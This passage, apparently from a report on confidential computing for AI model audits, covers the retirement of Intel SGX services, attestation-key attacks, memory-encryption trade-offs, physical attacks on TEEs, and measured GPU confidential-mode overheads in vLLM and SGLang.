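Intel vice-president Anil Rao said in *Rising to the Challenge* that the company had moved its consumer chips towards other security technologies but would keep SGX on its Xeon server processors, where it was "full steam ahead". Microsoft, Alibaba, IBM and OVH were among the cloud companies offering SGX at the time.

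The second withdrawal did affect servers. Older SGX machines used a form of attestation called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), in which Intel itself checked each report through an online service. Commercial users needed a licence from Intel to use it in production. Intel closed the service on 2 April 2025, explaining that many of the products that used it were no longer supported and that newer ones worked only with DCAP. It suggested two replacements of its own, DCAP and a paid service now called Tiber Trust Authority. Anyone whose program still sent reports to the old service had to rewrite that part of the program. Machines that supported only EPID had no equivalent service to switch to.

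The notice for this closure was much longer. Intel restricted the service's test environment from 29 September 2024, according to its *End of Life Announcement*. Some users expected the closure even earlier. Secret Network, a blockchain whose participants run SGX machines to keep transaction data private, scheduled its move to DCAP for 21 May 2024 because it expected the closure the following year, so it had at least ten months' notice. To make the move, its developers had to test DCAP on recent Xeon hardware and get every participant to upgrade on the same schedule.

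In late 2025, Secret Network's *Upcoming Network Upgrades* gave participants about 60 days to replace older Xeon E machines. The network made that decision itself, but it did so because Intel had stopped supporting those machines.

Intel first announced in late 2022 that it would retire two old versions of its certificate service, giving some customers years to prepare. In Scott_R_Intel's *End of Life Reminder (Oct 31, 2025)*, a company moderator gave the deadline as October 2025. Intel later moved it to April 2026 and then, according to Scott_R_Intel's *Intel® SGX PCS API versions 2 and 3*, to 13 May. Intel also expects to stop updating the Windows versions of its SGX and DCAP software by the end of 2026, while continuing to update the Linux versions.

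The SGX episode is good evidence that a vendor can end a security feature that other companies' products depend on. It is weaker evidence that NVIDIA or Intel would suddenly abandon the server hardware used for AI, whose customers are larger and pay more. Auditors are more likely to face slow withdrawal. A treaty or licensing rule might last for decades, and a developer might keep a GPU running after its maker has stopped supplying firmware fixes. An auditor who may need to recheck an old score should save the certificates, reference values and revocation responses with the report, because the services that supplied them may have closed by then.

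### Shared failure across one vendor's users

Otherwise unrelated customers can fail together if they rely on the same manufacturer. In 2025, researchers published WireTap, an attack that extracted an attestation key from an Intel server processor. Phala, which sells confidential computing services, reported that the researchers' demonstrations covered its own blockchain network and two others, Secret Network and Crust. The three networks had different developers and software, but all accepted keys certified by Intel.

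The consequences were limited. Secret Network said that the researchers had worked only on its test network and that the attack affected only third-generation Xeon Scalable processors. It stopped accepting new machines so that nobody could join with a forged attestation. Phala found no sign of a compromise in its own assessment of its network, and announced that it would move away from SGX altogether.

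An attacker can cause this kind of failure without breaking every chip. TEE.fail, a later attack, included an automated program that produced fake attestations with one genuine Intel key. Any verifier that trusted Intel's certificates would have accepted them. Intel updated its revocation lists and asked everyone who checks SGX or TDX reports to download the lists again after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. The update helped only those who did so. Intel noted that the sample checking tool supplied with the program used a stored copy of the old list and would keep accepting the fakes.

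A similar flaw in NVIDIA's GPUs could affect a bank's customer data, a developer's weights and an auditor's test results at the same time. A regulator that used the same GPU model to check every developer would lose confidence in all its evidence. It would also have to reconsider scores it had already accepted, because someone might have found the flaw long before the researchers did.

### Protected access to commercial models

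A customer can run an open model on a rented confidential virtual machine with an H100. Customers cannot obtain the weights of closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, so the company that serves the model has to run it in a TEE and pass the attestation on to them.

None of the four services Ansari examined, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, did this in May 2026. Google offered Confidential VMs in Vertex AI Workbench, its tool for building models, but not for answers from Gemini or the partner models it hosts. Ansari rated the feature "near-term", meaning a regulator could expect companies to provide it within two or three years.

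His finding probably still holds for the four companies in December, since later announcements do not contradict it. Apple's expansion in June serves users of Apple devices, and Google's TPU 8tx is a system for select customers' own data centres, not a feature of the Vertex AI service. Cohere sells protected inference to businesses, but it was not one of the four.

Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service because it largely repeats what OpenAI offers. That is reasonable for most of the twenty mechanisms he studied, but less so here, because Microsoft runs the machines and already rents out confidential hardware.

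### What common standards make portable

Several industry standards make it easier to switch suppliers. They deal more with evidence formats and how devices communicate than with whom to trust.

| Standard | What suppliers can share | What stays with each supplier |
|---|---|---|
| IETF remote attestation (RATS) | Names for the parties involved, and formats for evidence and results | The measurements themselves and their reference values |
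| SPDM | Messages by which two devices prove their identity and agree on keys | Device keys and the certificates behind them |
| TDISP | Steps by which a device joins a confidential virtual machine | The processor features and device firmware that carry them out |
| Confidential Containers | Tools for starting protected applications and releasing keys to them | Drivers, firmware and the list of approved hardware |

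The attestation architecture published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, separates the machine that produces evidence, the software that checks it and the person who acts on the result, so one checking program can cover several makes of chip. In January 2025, Intel extended the software for its Trust Authority service to NVIDIA's GPUs and, as a preview, to AMD's SEV-SNP. An auditor with a mixture of machines would have less software to manage, but would rely on Intel to check AMD's chips too.

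A published standard is also useless until every part of the machine supports it. TDISP, for example, is meant to let a GPU work directly with a virtual machine's protected memory. Intel built the necessary features, which it calls TDX Connect, into its Xeon 6 processors, and NVIDIA planned matching support in Blackwell. But Intel warned that operating systems and devices would probably not be ready until later in 2025. Customers who bought the processor early had no compatible devices to use the feature with.

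Confidential Containers goes furthest towards portability. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes its May release as built from open-source components, except for the key vault, which needs special hardware. NVIDIA says the design combines GPU evidence with Trustee, an open-source attestation service. In its guide to the software, NVIDIA describes the general procedures as not specific to its products and refers readers to the open-source project for instructions on running attestation in production.

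If the developer in the audit example replaced its Intel servers with AMD ones, the packaged test program could probably stay the same. *EnclaveX* describes software designed to work with TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA without changes to the AI application, although it reports experiments only on TDX. The auditor would still have to accept AMD's root certificate, obtain AMD's reference values and learn which AMD security settings to require. Replacing NVIDIA's GPUs would be harder, because much AI software depends on NVIDIA's CUDA. The developer might have to adapt the model's code, and the auditor would then need to confirm that the adapted model still behaved like the original.

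### Arguments for having few vendors

In his April 2026 paper on hardware governance, Ansari argues that hardware-based rules are practical partly because so few companies make advanced chips. A government can more easily ask a handful of firms to add a feature than it can ask hundreds. He warns that this opportunity is shrinking. He cites estimates that on-chip computation meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips contained them. By then, more countries may have their own chip manufacturers.

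Having only a few designs also makes better use of scarce expertise. Gu and colleagues studied the H100, and their findings were relevant to customers and auditors wherever that chip was used. If ten manufacturers had each sold a different closed design, the same team could have studied only one or two, and auditors would have had less evidence for trusting the rest. This argument depends on outsiders being able to examine the design, so it is weaker for firmware that the vendor keeps secret.

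Intel can repair faults across all its processors, as NVIDIA can with its GPUs' firmware. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a process called TCB Recovery, in which Intel adds corrected, signed components to the trusted computing base (TCB) and the relevant parties install them. Independent suppliers would have to coordinate to do the same.

The manufacturer also controls when verifiers can use its service to enforce security updates. In *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*, company moderator Sahira_Intel announced that Intel was postponing the date from which verifiers could use its EPID service to require certain 2022 security updates, because of feedback from partners and faults on some of the affected products. The new target was no later than 18 April 2023. The delay may well have prevented working machines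 from failing their checks, but a customer who wanted to reject unpatched machines sooner could not use Intel's service to do it.

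## Memory encryption: its cost and its limits

An attestation from Intel or AMD shows an auditor that a machine encrypts its memory, but not how well that encryption resists attack. That depends on how the manufacturer balanced security, speed and storage when designing the chip.

### What happens when data leaves the chip

A processor keeps the data it is working on in caches, which are small, fast stores inside the chip. Other data sits in main memory, on separate modules that plug into the motherboard, and travels to and from the chip over wires called the memory bus. Anyone who can open the server can reach both the modules and the wires.

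An Intel technical paper (2026) describes an encryption engine on the route between the processor and memory. Data travels in 64-byte blocks called cache lines. The engine encrypts each line with AES, a standard cipher, as it leaves the chip and decrypts it when it returns. In the basic scheme, the processor makes the key from a secret fused into the chip at manufacture and a value that can change at each restart. TDX reserves additional keys so that it can encrypt each confidential virtual machine's memory with a different key.

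Data is unencrypted inside the chip, so the hardware needs another way to stop the hypervisor from reading it. TDX marks each line with a bit that shows whether it belongs to a confidential virtual machine. If the hypervisor tries to read such a line, the hardware returns a fixed pattern instead of the data. SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs, also depends on access checks. All SGX programs on a machine share one encryption key, according to Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, so the key does not isolate them from each other. A rogue administrator with only software access therefore has to get past the access checks. Encryption mainly protects against someone who can open the machine.

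### The price of each protection

Encryption keeps data secret, but an attacker can alter data without being able to read it. A stronger design also detects changes, and the strongest also detects when someone has put back an old copy of the data, known as a replay attack. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, explains why the first version of SGX needed all three protections. Without replay protection, an attacker could get the processor to run a forged program while it reported the identity of a genuine one, which would make the attestation worthless.

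Keeping memory contents secret adds little overhead. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for low-overhead memory protection, explains that Intel and AMD were able to encrypt all of a machine's memory because they chose a form of AES that stores no extra data. The encryption adds only a short delay to each memory access.

Detecting changes takes storage as well. The processor uses a secret key to compute a check value for each line, stores it, and recomputes it when the line is read back. If the two values differ, someone has altered the line or the memory has failed. An 8-byte check value for every 64-byte line adds 12.5%, so 1,024 gigabytes of protected data would need another 128 gigabytes. Fetching the check values also uses some of the memory's bandwidth.

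Check values alone do not stop a replay, because an old line still matches its old check value. The processor also needs a record of which version of each line is current. Early SGX gave every line a counter that changed at each write and used it to calculate the check value. But the counters were also in main memory, where an attacker could restore old ones. SGX therefore grouped the counters in eights and gave each group its own check value and a counter one level up. It repeated this until the top level was small enough to keep inside the chip.

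According to Gueron, protecting 96 megabytes of data in SGX took 24 megabytes of check values and counters and about 1.7 megabytes for the upper levels, adding 27% to the data. With gaps for alignment, the whole region occupied 128 megabytes. In the worst case, reading one line meant fetching the line itself, its check value, its counter and three levels above, which took six memory reads instead of one. A small cache of recently used counters could cut this to two.

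Gueron measured how memory protection affected speed by running a Go-playing program on ten inputs, in a test designed so that the protection would cause nearly all of the loss. The loss ranged from 2.2% to 14%, depending on how often the program needed main memory, and averaged 5.5%.

These losses are modest, but the program fit in 96 megabytes. Each extra level of counters multiplies the protected memory by eight and adds a trip to memory. Four more levels would protect 384 gigabytes, a plausible amount for a server, but would need about 103 gigabytes of extra storage and up to ten trips to read a single line.

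### Why Intel gave up the stronger checks

Intel limited SGX's protected memory to 128 or 256 megabytes on its consumer chips because checking the counters took longer as the memory grew, according to *SecScale* (2024). That was enough for a password manager or a film's decryption keys, but even a language model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

By then, cloud customers wanted to run whole applications inside SGX. Johnson and colleagues, who all worked at Intel, describe how the company adapted it for large servers. They looked at several ways to shrink the tree of counters and reduce its effect on speed, but eventually removed the tree. Their paper's comparison of the two designs shows that both protect against malicious software, but the server version no longer detects changes or replays by an attacker using hardware.

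Memory encryption without counters keeps data secret from an attacker who sees the encrypted data only once, but not from one who watches it change. Identical data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so the second attacker can tell when a value recurs.

Intel's TDX has the same limits. Its standard mode has no check values, but an optional mode, called cryptographic integrity, adds one of 28 or 29 bits to each line. The processor stores this value in the part of the memory module that normally holds error-correcting codes, so it uses no extra memory or bandwidth. However, this leaves less room for correcting ordinary memory faults, which makes the machine less reliable. The check is also weaker than the one in early SGX. A random change would pass a 28-bit check about once in 268 million attempts, compared with once in 72 quadrillion for SGX's 56-bit values.

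The table compares the designs as they stand against someone with physical access to the memory.

| Design | Protected memory | Secrecy | Detects changes | Detects old data | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early SGX | 96 MB | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 27% |
| TDX, standard mode | Up to a whole server | Partial | No | No | Almost none |
| TDX, cryptographic integrity | Up to a whole server | Partial | Partial | No | Almost none, but less error correction |

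Intel's decision made it practical to protect something as large as a language model on an ordinary server. It is less clear whether Intel had to give up replay protection to do this. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) proposes a different design that detects replays, and reports that it ran 10% slower than the form of AES that Intel and AMD use. Manufacturers would have to build the design into new chips, so it does not help owners of current servers. But if the result holds up in a real product, many customers with sensitive data would probably accept the slowdown.

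### Access control instead of encryption on the GPU

NVIDIA's H100, by contrast, does not encrypt its own memory, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) notes. It relies on access control instead. The GPU's arithmetic circuits cannot read or write outside a protected region of memory, according to NVIDIA's slides *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*. Because the data inside that region needs no encryption, the circuits can work on it at full speed.

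The H100 does not encrypt the data in its memory. That memory is in the same package as the GPU chip, so its wires are much harder to reach than those of a removable module, but an attacker who did reach them could read the data directly.

Chrapek and colleagues write that a newer NVIDIA GPU, the B100, encrypts both its memory and its links to other GPUs. They could not measure the resulting slowdown because no cloud company offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time. They expect it to be noticeable, because memory encryption accounted for much of the performance loss they found on CPUs.

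### Language models inside a processor's TEE

Those processor measurements are the most detailed test of how memory protection affects an AI workload's performance. The ETH Zurich team ran three sizes of Meta's Llama2 model (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) entirely inside Intel's TEEs. Intel provided hardware and other support for the study. Each server had two fifth-generation Xeon processors with AMX, a set of built-in circuits for matrix arithmetic.

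The team compared SGX and TDX with the same servers running unprotected. They also tested an ordinary virtual machine to separate the overhead of security from that of virtualization. For comparison, they rented an H100 from Microsoft's Azure cloud and ran the smallest model on it with confidential mode on and off.

| Set-up | Compared with | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine, one processor | Unprotected server | 1.8–5.4% |
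| SGX, one processor | Unprotected server | 4.8–6.2% |
| TDX, one processor | Unprotected server | 5.5–10.7% |
| TDX, one processor | Ordinary virtual machine | 3.0–7.0% |
| TDX, two processors | Unprotected server | 12.1–23.8% |
| H100 in confidential mode | Same type of GPU, unprotected virtual machine | 4.4–7.5% |

The processor rows cover both throughput and the added time per token. Five other small models, including Llama3 8B and Falcon 7B, had overheads of 3.1% to 13.1%, so the result does not seem specific to Llama2.

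Much of TDX's performance loss comes from virtualization, which most cloud customers already use. For them, 3% to 7% is a fairer estimate of the overhead that protection adds. The H100 row also uses a virtual machine as its baseline, so it is more comparable to this figure than to the higher one.

On one processor, every set-up generated tokens faster than a person reads, which the team took to be 200 milliseconds a word. The largest model did not fit in one processor's memory, and with TDX on two processors it generated tokens more slowly than this reading speed.

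Overhead is higher with two processors partly because data has to pass between them. Johnson and colleagues describe a separate encryption engine for that link, which detects changes and replays, so Intel protects data better between two processors than in main memory. The TDX software added to the overhead because it ignored instructions about where to place data, and each processor reaches its own memory modules faster than its neighbour's. SGX handled memory placement so poorly that its overhead reached 230%. That figure must refer to extra time, since throughput cannot fall by more than 100%, so tasks took about 3.3 times as long. Better software could remove some of this overhead without any change to the chip.

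The overhead also depends on batch size and input length. A server that handles many requests at once does more arithmetic for each byte it fetches, so the delay from encryption matters less. In tests of a compressed, 8-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model, TDX's throughput overhead fell from 9–11% with small batches to 6% or less with 64 requests at a time. Very long inputs raised it again, because the model had to fetch more stored data for each new token.

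Without the AMX circuits, the 8-bit model lost up to 96% of its throughput, mainly because the software had no efficient substitute for them. The same workload could therefore run much more slowly on an older Xeon without AMX than these results suggest.

Chrapek and colleagues also compared the cost of generating a million tokens, using Google's prices for spare cloud capacity. With one request at a time, the confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as TDX, because a small job left most of an expensive GPU idle. The gap closed at 128 simultaneous requests, and at fewer when inputs were longer. With four requests at a time, doubling the input length took the H100 from 86% more expensive than TDX to 10% cheaper.

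The exact crossover points will not last, because cloud prices change and Llama2 7B is a very small model by 2026 standards. But a processor's TEE will probably remain a sensible place for light work with a small model, and it has encrypted memory, which the H100 lacks. It could also suit the less demanding parts of a larger system. The team ran a complete document-search system, including its database, inside TDX and found an overhead of 6% to 7%. An auditor could reasonably run a scoring program or a small classifier this way. The developer's largest models would still need GPUs, where moving data to and from the processor adds overhead.

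### Physical attacks and the manufacturers' answers

In 2025 and 2026, researchers with physical access and inexpensive equipment defeated these protections on several Intel and AMD processors. KU Leuven said its team's equipment cost less than 50 euros, and SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reported that another team's cost under $1,000. The 2025 attacks worked on current server processors and also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which depends on the processor's own attestation.

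The 2026 case is weaker evidence about servers. A researcher reported extracting an SGX key from Gemini Lake, an older Intel platform. Intel (2026) replied that the work appeared to build on earlier research and relied on flaws Intel had already fixed, on a machine without the latest updates.

In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (September 2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations for the attack because it fell outside SEV-SNP's published threat model. AMD gave a different team the same answer a month later in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

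Intel took the same position but explained it at greater length. Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against changes or replays. It referred readers to the 2021 paper by Johnson and colleagues, which had made the same point. It also decided not to issue a CVE, the public catalogue number that security teams use to track a flaw. In a later notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that new results on more recent processors had not changed its position.

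Intel recommended the optional cryptographic integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against one of the attacks. An auditor could require this mode, but some risk would remain, because Intel's own 2026 paper rates secrecy in that mode as partial and replay protection as absent.

NVIDIA's position is less clear. Its *Trust & Threat Model* excludes all physical attacks, whereas Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only sophisticated ones, without saying which attacks count as sophisticated. Their white paper lists attaching equipment to the memory bus among the basic attacks that confidential mode should stop, but it relies on Intel or AMD to protect the virtual machine's memory, and neither company promises to stop such attacks.

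The threat model still includes malicious software. But when researchers reported in 2026 that a cloud host could infer data from TDX virtual machines, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) cited the company's guidance on writing safer programs as the remedy.

### Whether data-centre security fills the gap

Intel and AMD in effect rely on on-site physical security to protect the memory bus. SecurityWeek reported that Intel responded to the earlier of the 2025 attacks by urging customers to protect their machines physically. The researchers had confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the weakness, so owners of existing servers have few other options.

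There is a reasonable case for this approach. Large cloud companies restrict who can enter their data centres, few employees have any reason to open a server, and an intruder would have to open one unnoticed. Rob Stubbs, a reader commenting on a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, argued that TEEs are mainly useful for keeping out malicious code and proving what a machine is running. He wrote that protecting a whole computer from physical attack would require the anti-tamper mechanisms found in hardware security modules, specialised devices for guarding keys. In its defence, Intel also published the limits of its design four years before these attacks.

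Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, accepted that the attacks need physical access but wrote that this is "exactly the threat model" that such hardware is supposed to address. KU Leuven similarly argued that the technology is meant to shield data even from the cloud provider but does not fully do so.

Intel's own paper partly supports the critics. Johnson and colleagues wrote that most cloud companies would like to tell their customers "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data", whether deliberately or through a breach. But the table in the same paper shows that the server design cannot detect changes made with hardware. The design still gives most of that assurance to a customer worried about hackers or a curious administrator, but not to one worried about the cloud company itself, because the company decides who may open the server.

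As a partial remedy, Intel suggests that a machine's owner prove during attestation that it controls the machine. A bank could use this proof to confirm that its data is in a well-guarded data centre and not on a server in a stranger's basement. The bank would then be relying on the cloud company's guards, so it would still need some of the trust that the hardware was meant to make unnecessary. The proof is much less useful to an auditor when the guards work for the developer.

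## The cost of moving data between processor and GPU

Confidential mode hardly affects how fast a GPU calculates. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested a B300, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell data-centre GPUs, on matrix multiplication, the operation that dominates a language model's arithmetic. It reached 1,574 trillion calculations a second with confidential mode off and 1,570 trillion with it on. A chain of 96,000 multiplications that the GPU could complete without contacting the processor took 7.03 seconds with the mode off and 7.04 seconds with it on.

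The circuits keep their speed because, as on the H100, they work on unencrypted data. Yin and Wang describe Blackwell's memory as unencrypted, as do Verma and Drean (2026) in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, although Chrapek and colleagues had expected newer GPUs to lose speed to memory encryption. A separate test of the B300's memory showed a loss of about 9%, which Yin and Wang do not explain.

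With a single GPU, most of the performance loss comes from moving data between the processor and the GPU. The loss can be below 1% or close to 40%, depending on how often the software transfers data and whether it has to wait for the transfers to finish.

### How a transfer works

On an ordinary server, the GPU fetches data directly from the processor's memory while the processor does other work. A confidential virtual machine blocks this because no outside device may read its private memory. The driver therefore encrypts the data on a processor core and places it in a staging buffer that the GPU can read. The GPU fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Results return by the reverse route.

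The detour cut the B300's transfer speed from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second. Transfer speed on an H200, from the older Hopper generation, fell to about 10, so the limit predates Blackwell, the B300's generation.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai, gives part of the reason. They found that the driver encrypts with only about one processor core per GPU, and one core can manage at most 13.9 gigabytes a second. Adding threads did not help, and with 16 threads, transfers to the GPU slowed from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes a second.

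Yin and Wang got around this limit by opening several CUDA contexts, which are separate working sessions with the GPU. On an RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell GPU for ordinary servers, 24 contexts raised the total transfer rate from about 5 to 35 gigabytes a second. But eight contexts took 5.2 seconds to create, so the method suits large, occasional transfers such as loading a model.

Confidential mode also reverses the usual advice to pin data, which means locking it in place in the processor's memory so that the GPU can fetch it faster. On an unprotected B300, Verma and Drean measured 55.7 gigabytes a second for pinned memory and 19.2 for ordinary memory. In confidential mode, they measured 4 to 11 for pinned memory and 15 for ordinary memory. They suspect that NVIDIA has not optimised the pinned route for confidential mode, but only NVIDIA could confirm this.

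Transfer speed matters when a developer loads a model, but much less once the model is answering questions, because the weights stay on the GPU and only a few kilobytes cross for each token. Each small transfer still carries a fixed delay, however. Asad and Grunseid found that setting up the encryption took 3 to 6 microseconds for any transfer of up to 64 kilobytes.

Copies also stop overlapping in confidential mode. A program can normally request a copy and carry on while the hardware completes it, but in this mode the request can hold up the program until the copy finishes. Yin and Wang tested this by sending 32-byte copies from the GPU through one queue and then through sixteen at once. With confidential mode off, the extra queues cut the average time per copy from 17 to 13 microseconds. With it on, the average stayed at about 40 because the copies went through one after another.

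### The price of each command

A language model produces answers in decoding steps, each of which adds one token for every request in the batch. During each step, the processor sends the GPU many commands, such as "run this calculation", over the protected connection.

Asad and Grunseid measured the price of a command on a B200, with no AI software running that might blur the result. A command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of 12.25. They then turned this into a formula:

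added time per step = commands per step × added time per command

They applied the formula to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. It was running Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, for eight requests at a time. They report that vLLM sends about 185 commands per step, so the formula gives 185 × 12.25 microseconds, or about 2.27 milliseconds.

| | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
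|---|---|---|
| Time per command | 3.45 microseconds | 15.7 microseconds |
| Time per decoding step | 4.51 milliseconds | About 6.8 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second, eight requests | 1,772 | 1,179 |

The measured step time grew by the amount the formula gives. Throughput fell by about 33%, a slowdown factor of 1.50. Encryption took only 0.5% of the processor's time, so a faster cipher would not have helped much.

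The match between the formula and the measured delay is weaker evidence than it looks. Asad and Grunseid don't show a separate count of the 185 commands, and dividing the measured delay by the added time per command gives the same number. The formula also fits poorly in one of their own tests, which used a simplified imitation of a language model that sent 181 commands per step. The formula predicts 2.2 milliseconds of added time per step, but the measured increase was 3.7 milliseconds. They call 12 microseconds per command a minimum, which is a safer reading than their claim that the formula predicted the penalty exactly.

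Recording the commands in advance removes most of this delay. NVIDIA's software can store a fixed sequence of commands, called a CUDA graph, and replay it with a single command. In the simplified model, confidential mode made a step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent each command separately, but 1.04 times as long when it replayed the whole step from a graph.

Real serving software gains less because it cannot always record a whole step. According to Asad and Grunseid, vLLM breaks its recording at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, which leaves the 185 commands. When they turned graphs off altogether, the overhead was much higher, at 48%, with vLLM producing 246 tokens a second without protection and 127 with it. Verma and Drean likewise found that running vLLM without graphs added 25 to 35 percentage points to the decoding penalty.

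Larger batches also help because one set of commands serves every request in the batch. If more arithmetic on the GPU makes a step longer, the fixed 2.27 milliseconds of added time becomes a smaller share of it. Asad and Grunseid project that the added time would fall towards 15% of the normal step at the batch sizes of a busy service. By their formula, that would require a normal step of about 15 milliseconds.

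Longer prompts also reduce the overhead. When Verma and Drean ran Google's Gemma 4 31B on one B300 with eight requests at a time, the overhead was 22% with prompts of 128 tokens and 11% with prompts of 8,192. An auditor with thousands of test questions can send them in large batches, so it would probably lose less speed than a chat service with few users.

### Lost overlap in SGLang

Batching does not help when the software relies on copying data and calculating at the same time. SGLang, another open-source serving program, normally prepares the next decoding step while the GPU finishes the current one. To do this, it requests the new tokens and continues working while they arrive. In confidential mode, that request blocks SGLang's scheduler, so the GPU sits idle after finishing its step.

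Asad and Grunseid measured the effect on one B200 running Qwen3-8B with the standard release of SGLang 0.5.13. The overhead was 34% with 16 simultaneous requests and 39% with 64. At 64 requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time, compared with 74% without protection. It also drew less power, which is consistent with more idle time. A fixed delay per command would have mattered less as the batch grew, so it cannot explain the increase in overhead.

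They found further support in Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model whose design prevents SGLang from overlapping its steps. The model had no overlap to lose, and its overhead on the same release was only 1.7% to 2.8%.

The main fix moves the copy to a separate worker thread, which still has to wait for the tokens, but the scheduler can continue. Asad and Grunseid also stopped requesting pinned memory and changed the timer that SGLang uses to choose the fastest version of each calculation, because the usual timer is unreliable in confidential mode.

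With these patches, the overhead on one GPU was between -0.2% and 0.6% for 1 to 32 simultaneous requests, which is within measurement noise. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median overhead was 1.2% and the highest was 6.5%.

These figures come from Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model than the one that lost 34% to 39%. Larger models do more arithmetic per step, so this one would probably have lost less even without the patches. A better test of the patches is the time per token on one GPU, which they cut from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid describe that as matching the unprotected speed. The patches therefore seem to remove nearly all of the loss, although comparing the two models overstates their effect.

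A developer can't assume that SGLang already includes the repairs, even in a version newer than the one Asad and Grunseid tested, such as version 0.5.17 in NVIDIA's *SGLang Release 26.08*. They advise checking for the worker thread before relying on any overhead figure for a single GPU.

### From light use to heavy decoding

Yin and Wang, who work at Phala, ran several types of workload on one B300 with vLLM. Their results show that a single overhead percentage would be of little use to a buyer.

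| Work | Without protection | With protection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light load, GPT-OSS-120B | 1,193 tokens/s | 1,180 tokens/s | -1.1% |
| Heavy decoding, Qwen3.6-27B | 3,302 tokens/s | 2,873 tokens/s | -13.0% |
| Heavy decoding, Gemma-4-31B | 2,357 tokens/s | 2,022 tokens/s | -14.2% |
| Heavy decoding, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,282 tokens/s | 3,981 tokens/s | -24.7% |
| Heavy decoding, Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 5,583 tokens/s | 4,040 tokens/s | -27.6% |
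| First token after restoring cached context, Qwen2.5-3B | 405 milliseconds | 935 milliseconds | +131% |

The result for light load is weak evidence of how much work the GPU could have done, because requests arrived at a fixed rate of 1.19 a second and the GPU had spare time to make up for the delays. The heavy decoding results are more useful to a developer deciding how many GPUs to buy.

The two largest decoding losses came from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Choosing those parameters adds small exchanges between processor and GPU at every step, according to Yin and Wang.

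A serving program stores intermediate results from a conversation so that the model does not have to reread the whole conversation. If the GPU runs short of memory, the program can move those results to the processor's memory and fetch them later. Fetching them was slow for a different reason in this test, because each request transferred about 1.1 gibibytes and the transfer competed with the small copies that vLLM made at every step.

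Yin and Wang also cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 287 to 8.4 seconds. They divided the weights among eight CUDA contexts, which they opened before loading and closed in the background afterwards. A developer would notice the difference when restarting a failed service or switching models between audits.

Both times in this 34-fold improvement were measured in confidential mode, so it does not show how much protection slows loading. Even the slower protected connection could carry the 59 gibibytes of weights in about 6 seconds, so most of the 287 seconds must have come from how the standard loader organised its work. Giving that loader eight threads cut the time to 57 seconds, and an existing faster loader took 36 seconds.

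### Why the two teams disagree

Asad and Grunseid attribute the performance loss in vLLM to the overhead of sending commands, but Yin and Wang rule that out and attribute it to small copies. Which explanation is correct affects which fix a developer should try first.

When Yin and Wang tested Qwen3.6-27B with 128 simultaneous requests, protection lengthened each step from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds. Nearly all of the delay occurred in one type of operation, in which vLLM allocated new memory and copied a small table to the GPU. vLLM did this about six times per step, and each operation took an average of 32 microseconds without protection and 1,389 with it, or 44 times as long. Over the whole test, 1,138 of these copies accounted for 1,545 of the 1,561 milliseconds lost.

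Yin and Wang's evidence that commands don't cause the overhead is mixed. They cite the chain of 96,000 multiplications, but the GPU ran that chain from a single recording, so the test doesn't measure the overhead of sending many commands. They also report, without giving figures, that turning off recordings slowed both modes equally, which conflicts with Asad and Grunseid's direct measurements. Their third test is more persuasive, because vLLM ran slightly slower when they had it record whole steps, which should have removed most of the commands.

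Yin and Wang's explanation is also incomplete. Combining two of the small copies into one saved only about a millisecond per step, and reusing the same memory saved nothing, but turning off vLLM's overlapped scheduling left almost no difference between protected and unprotected speed. Yin and Wang estimate that setting up a copy takes about 330 microseconds, far less than the 1,389 they observed, so the copies probably spent most of the observed time waiting behind other transfers. If so, the underlying problem is lost overlap, as Asad and Grunseid found in SGLang.

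Differences between the two teams' workloads may explain much of the disagreement. At 12.25 microseconds each, 185 commands would account for only about a quarter of the 8.7 milliseconds Yin and Wang lost per step, although a larger model may send more commands. Small copies could also explain Asad and Grunseid's result. Six copies at 330 microseconds each would add 2.0 milliseconds, close to the 2.27 milliseconds they attribute to commands, so their vLLM result is consistent with either cause.

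Differences in software versions may also have contributed, but the papers do not give enough information to tell. Asad and Grunseid used vLLM 0.22.0 and NVIDIA driver 595.71.05 for this test. Yin and Wang used an older driver, 595.58.03, and whichever vLLM package was labelled "latest" at the time, but do not give its version number. The GPUs, models and batch sizes also differed, so knowing both vLLM versions would not settle the question.

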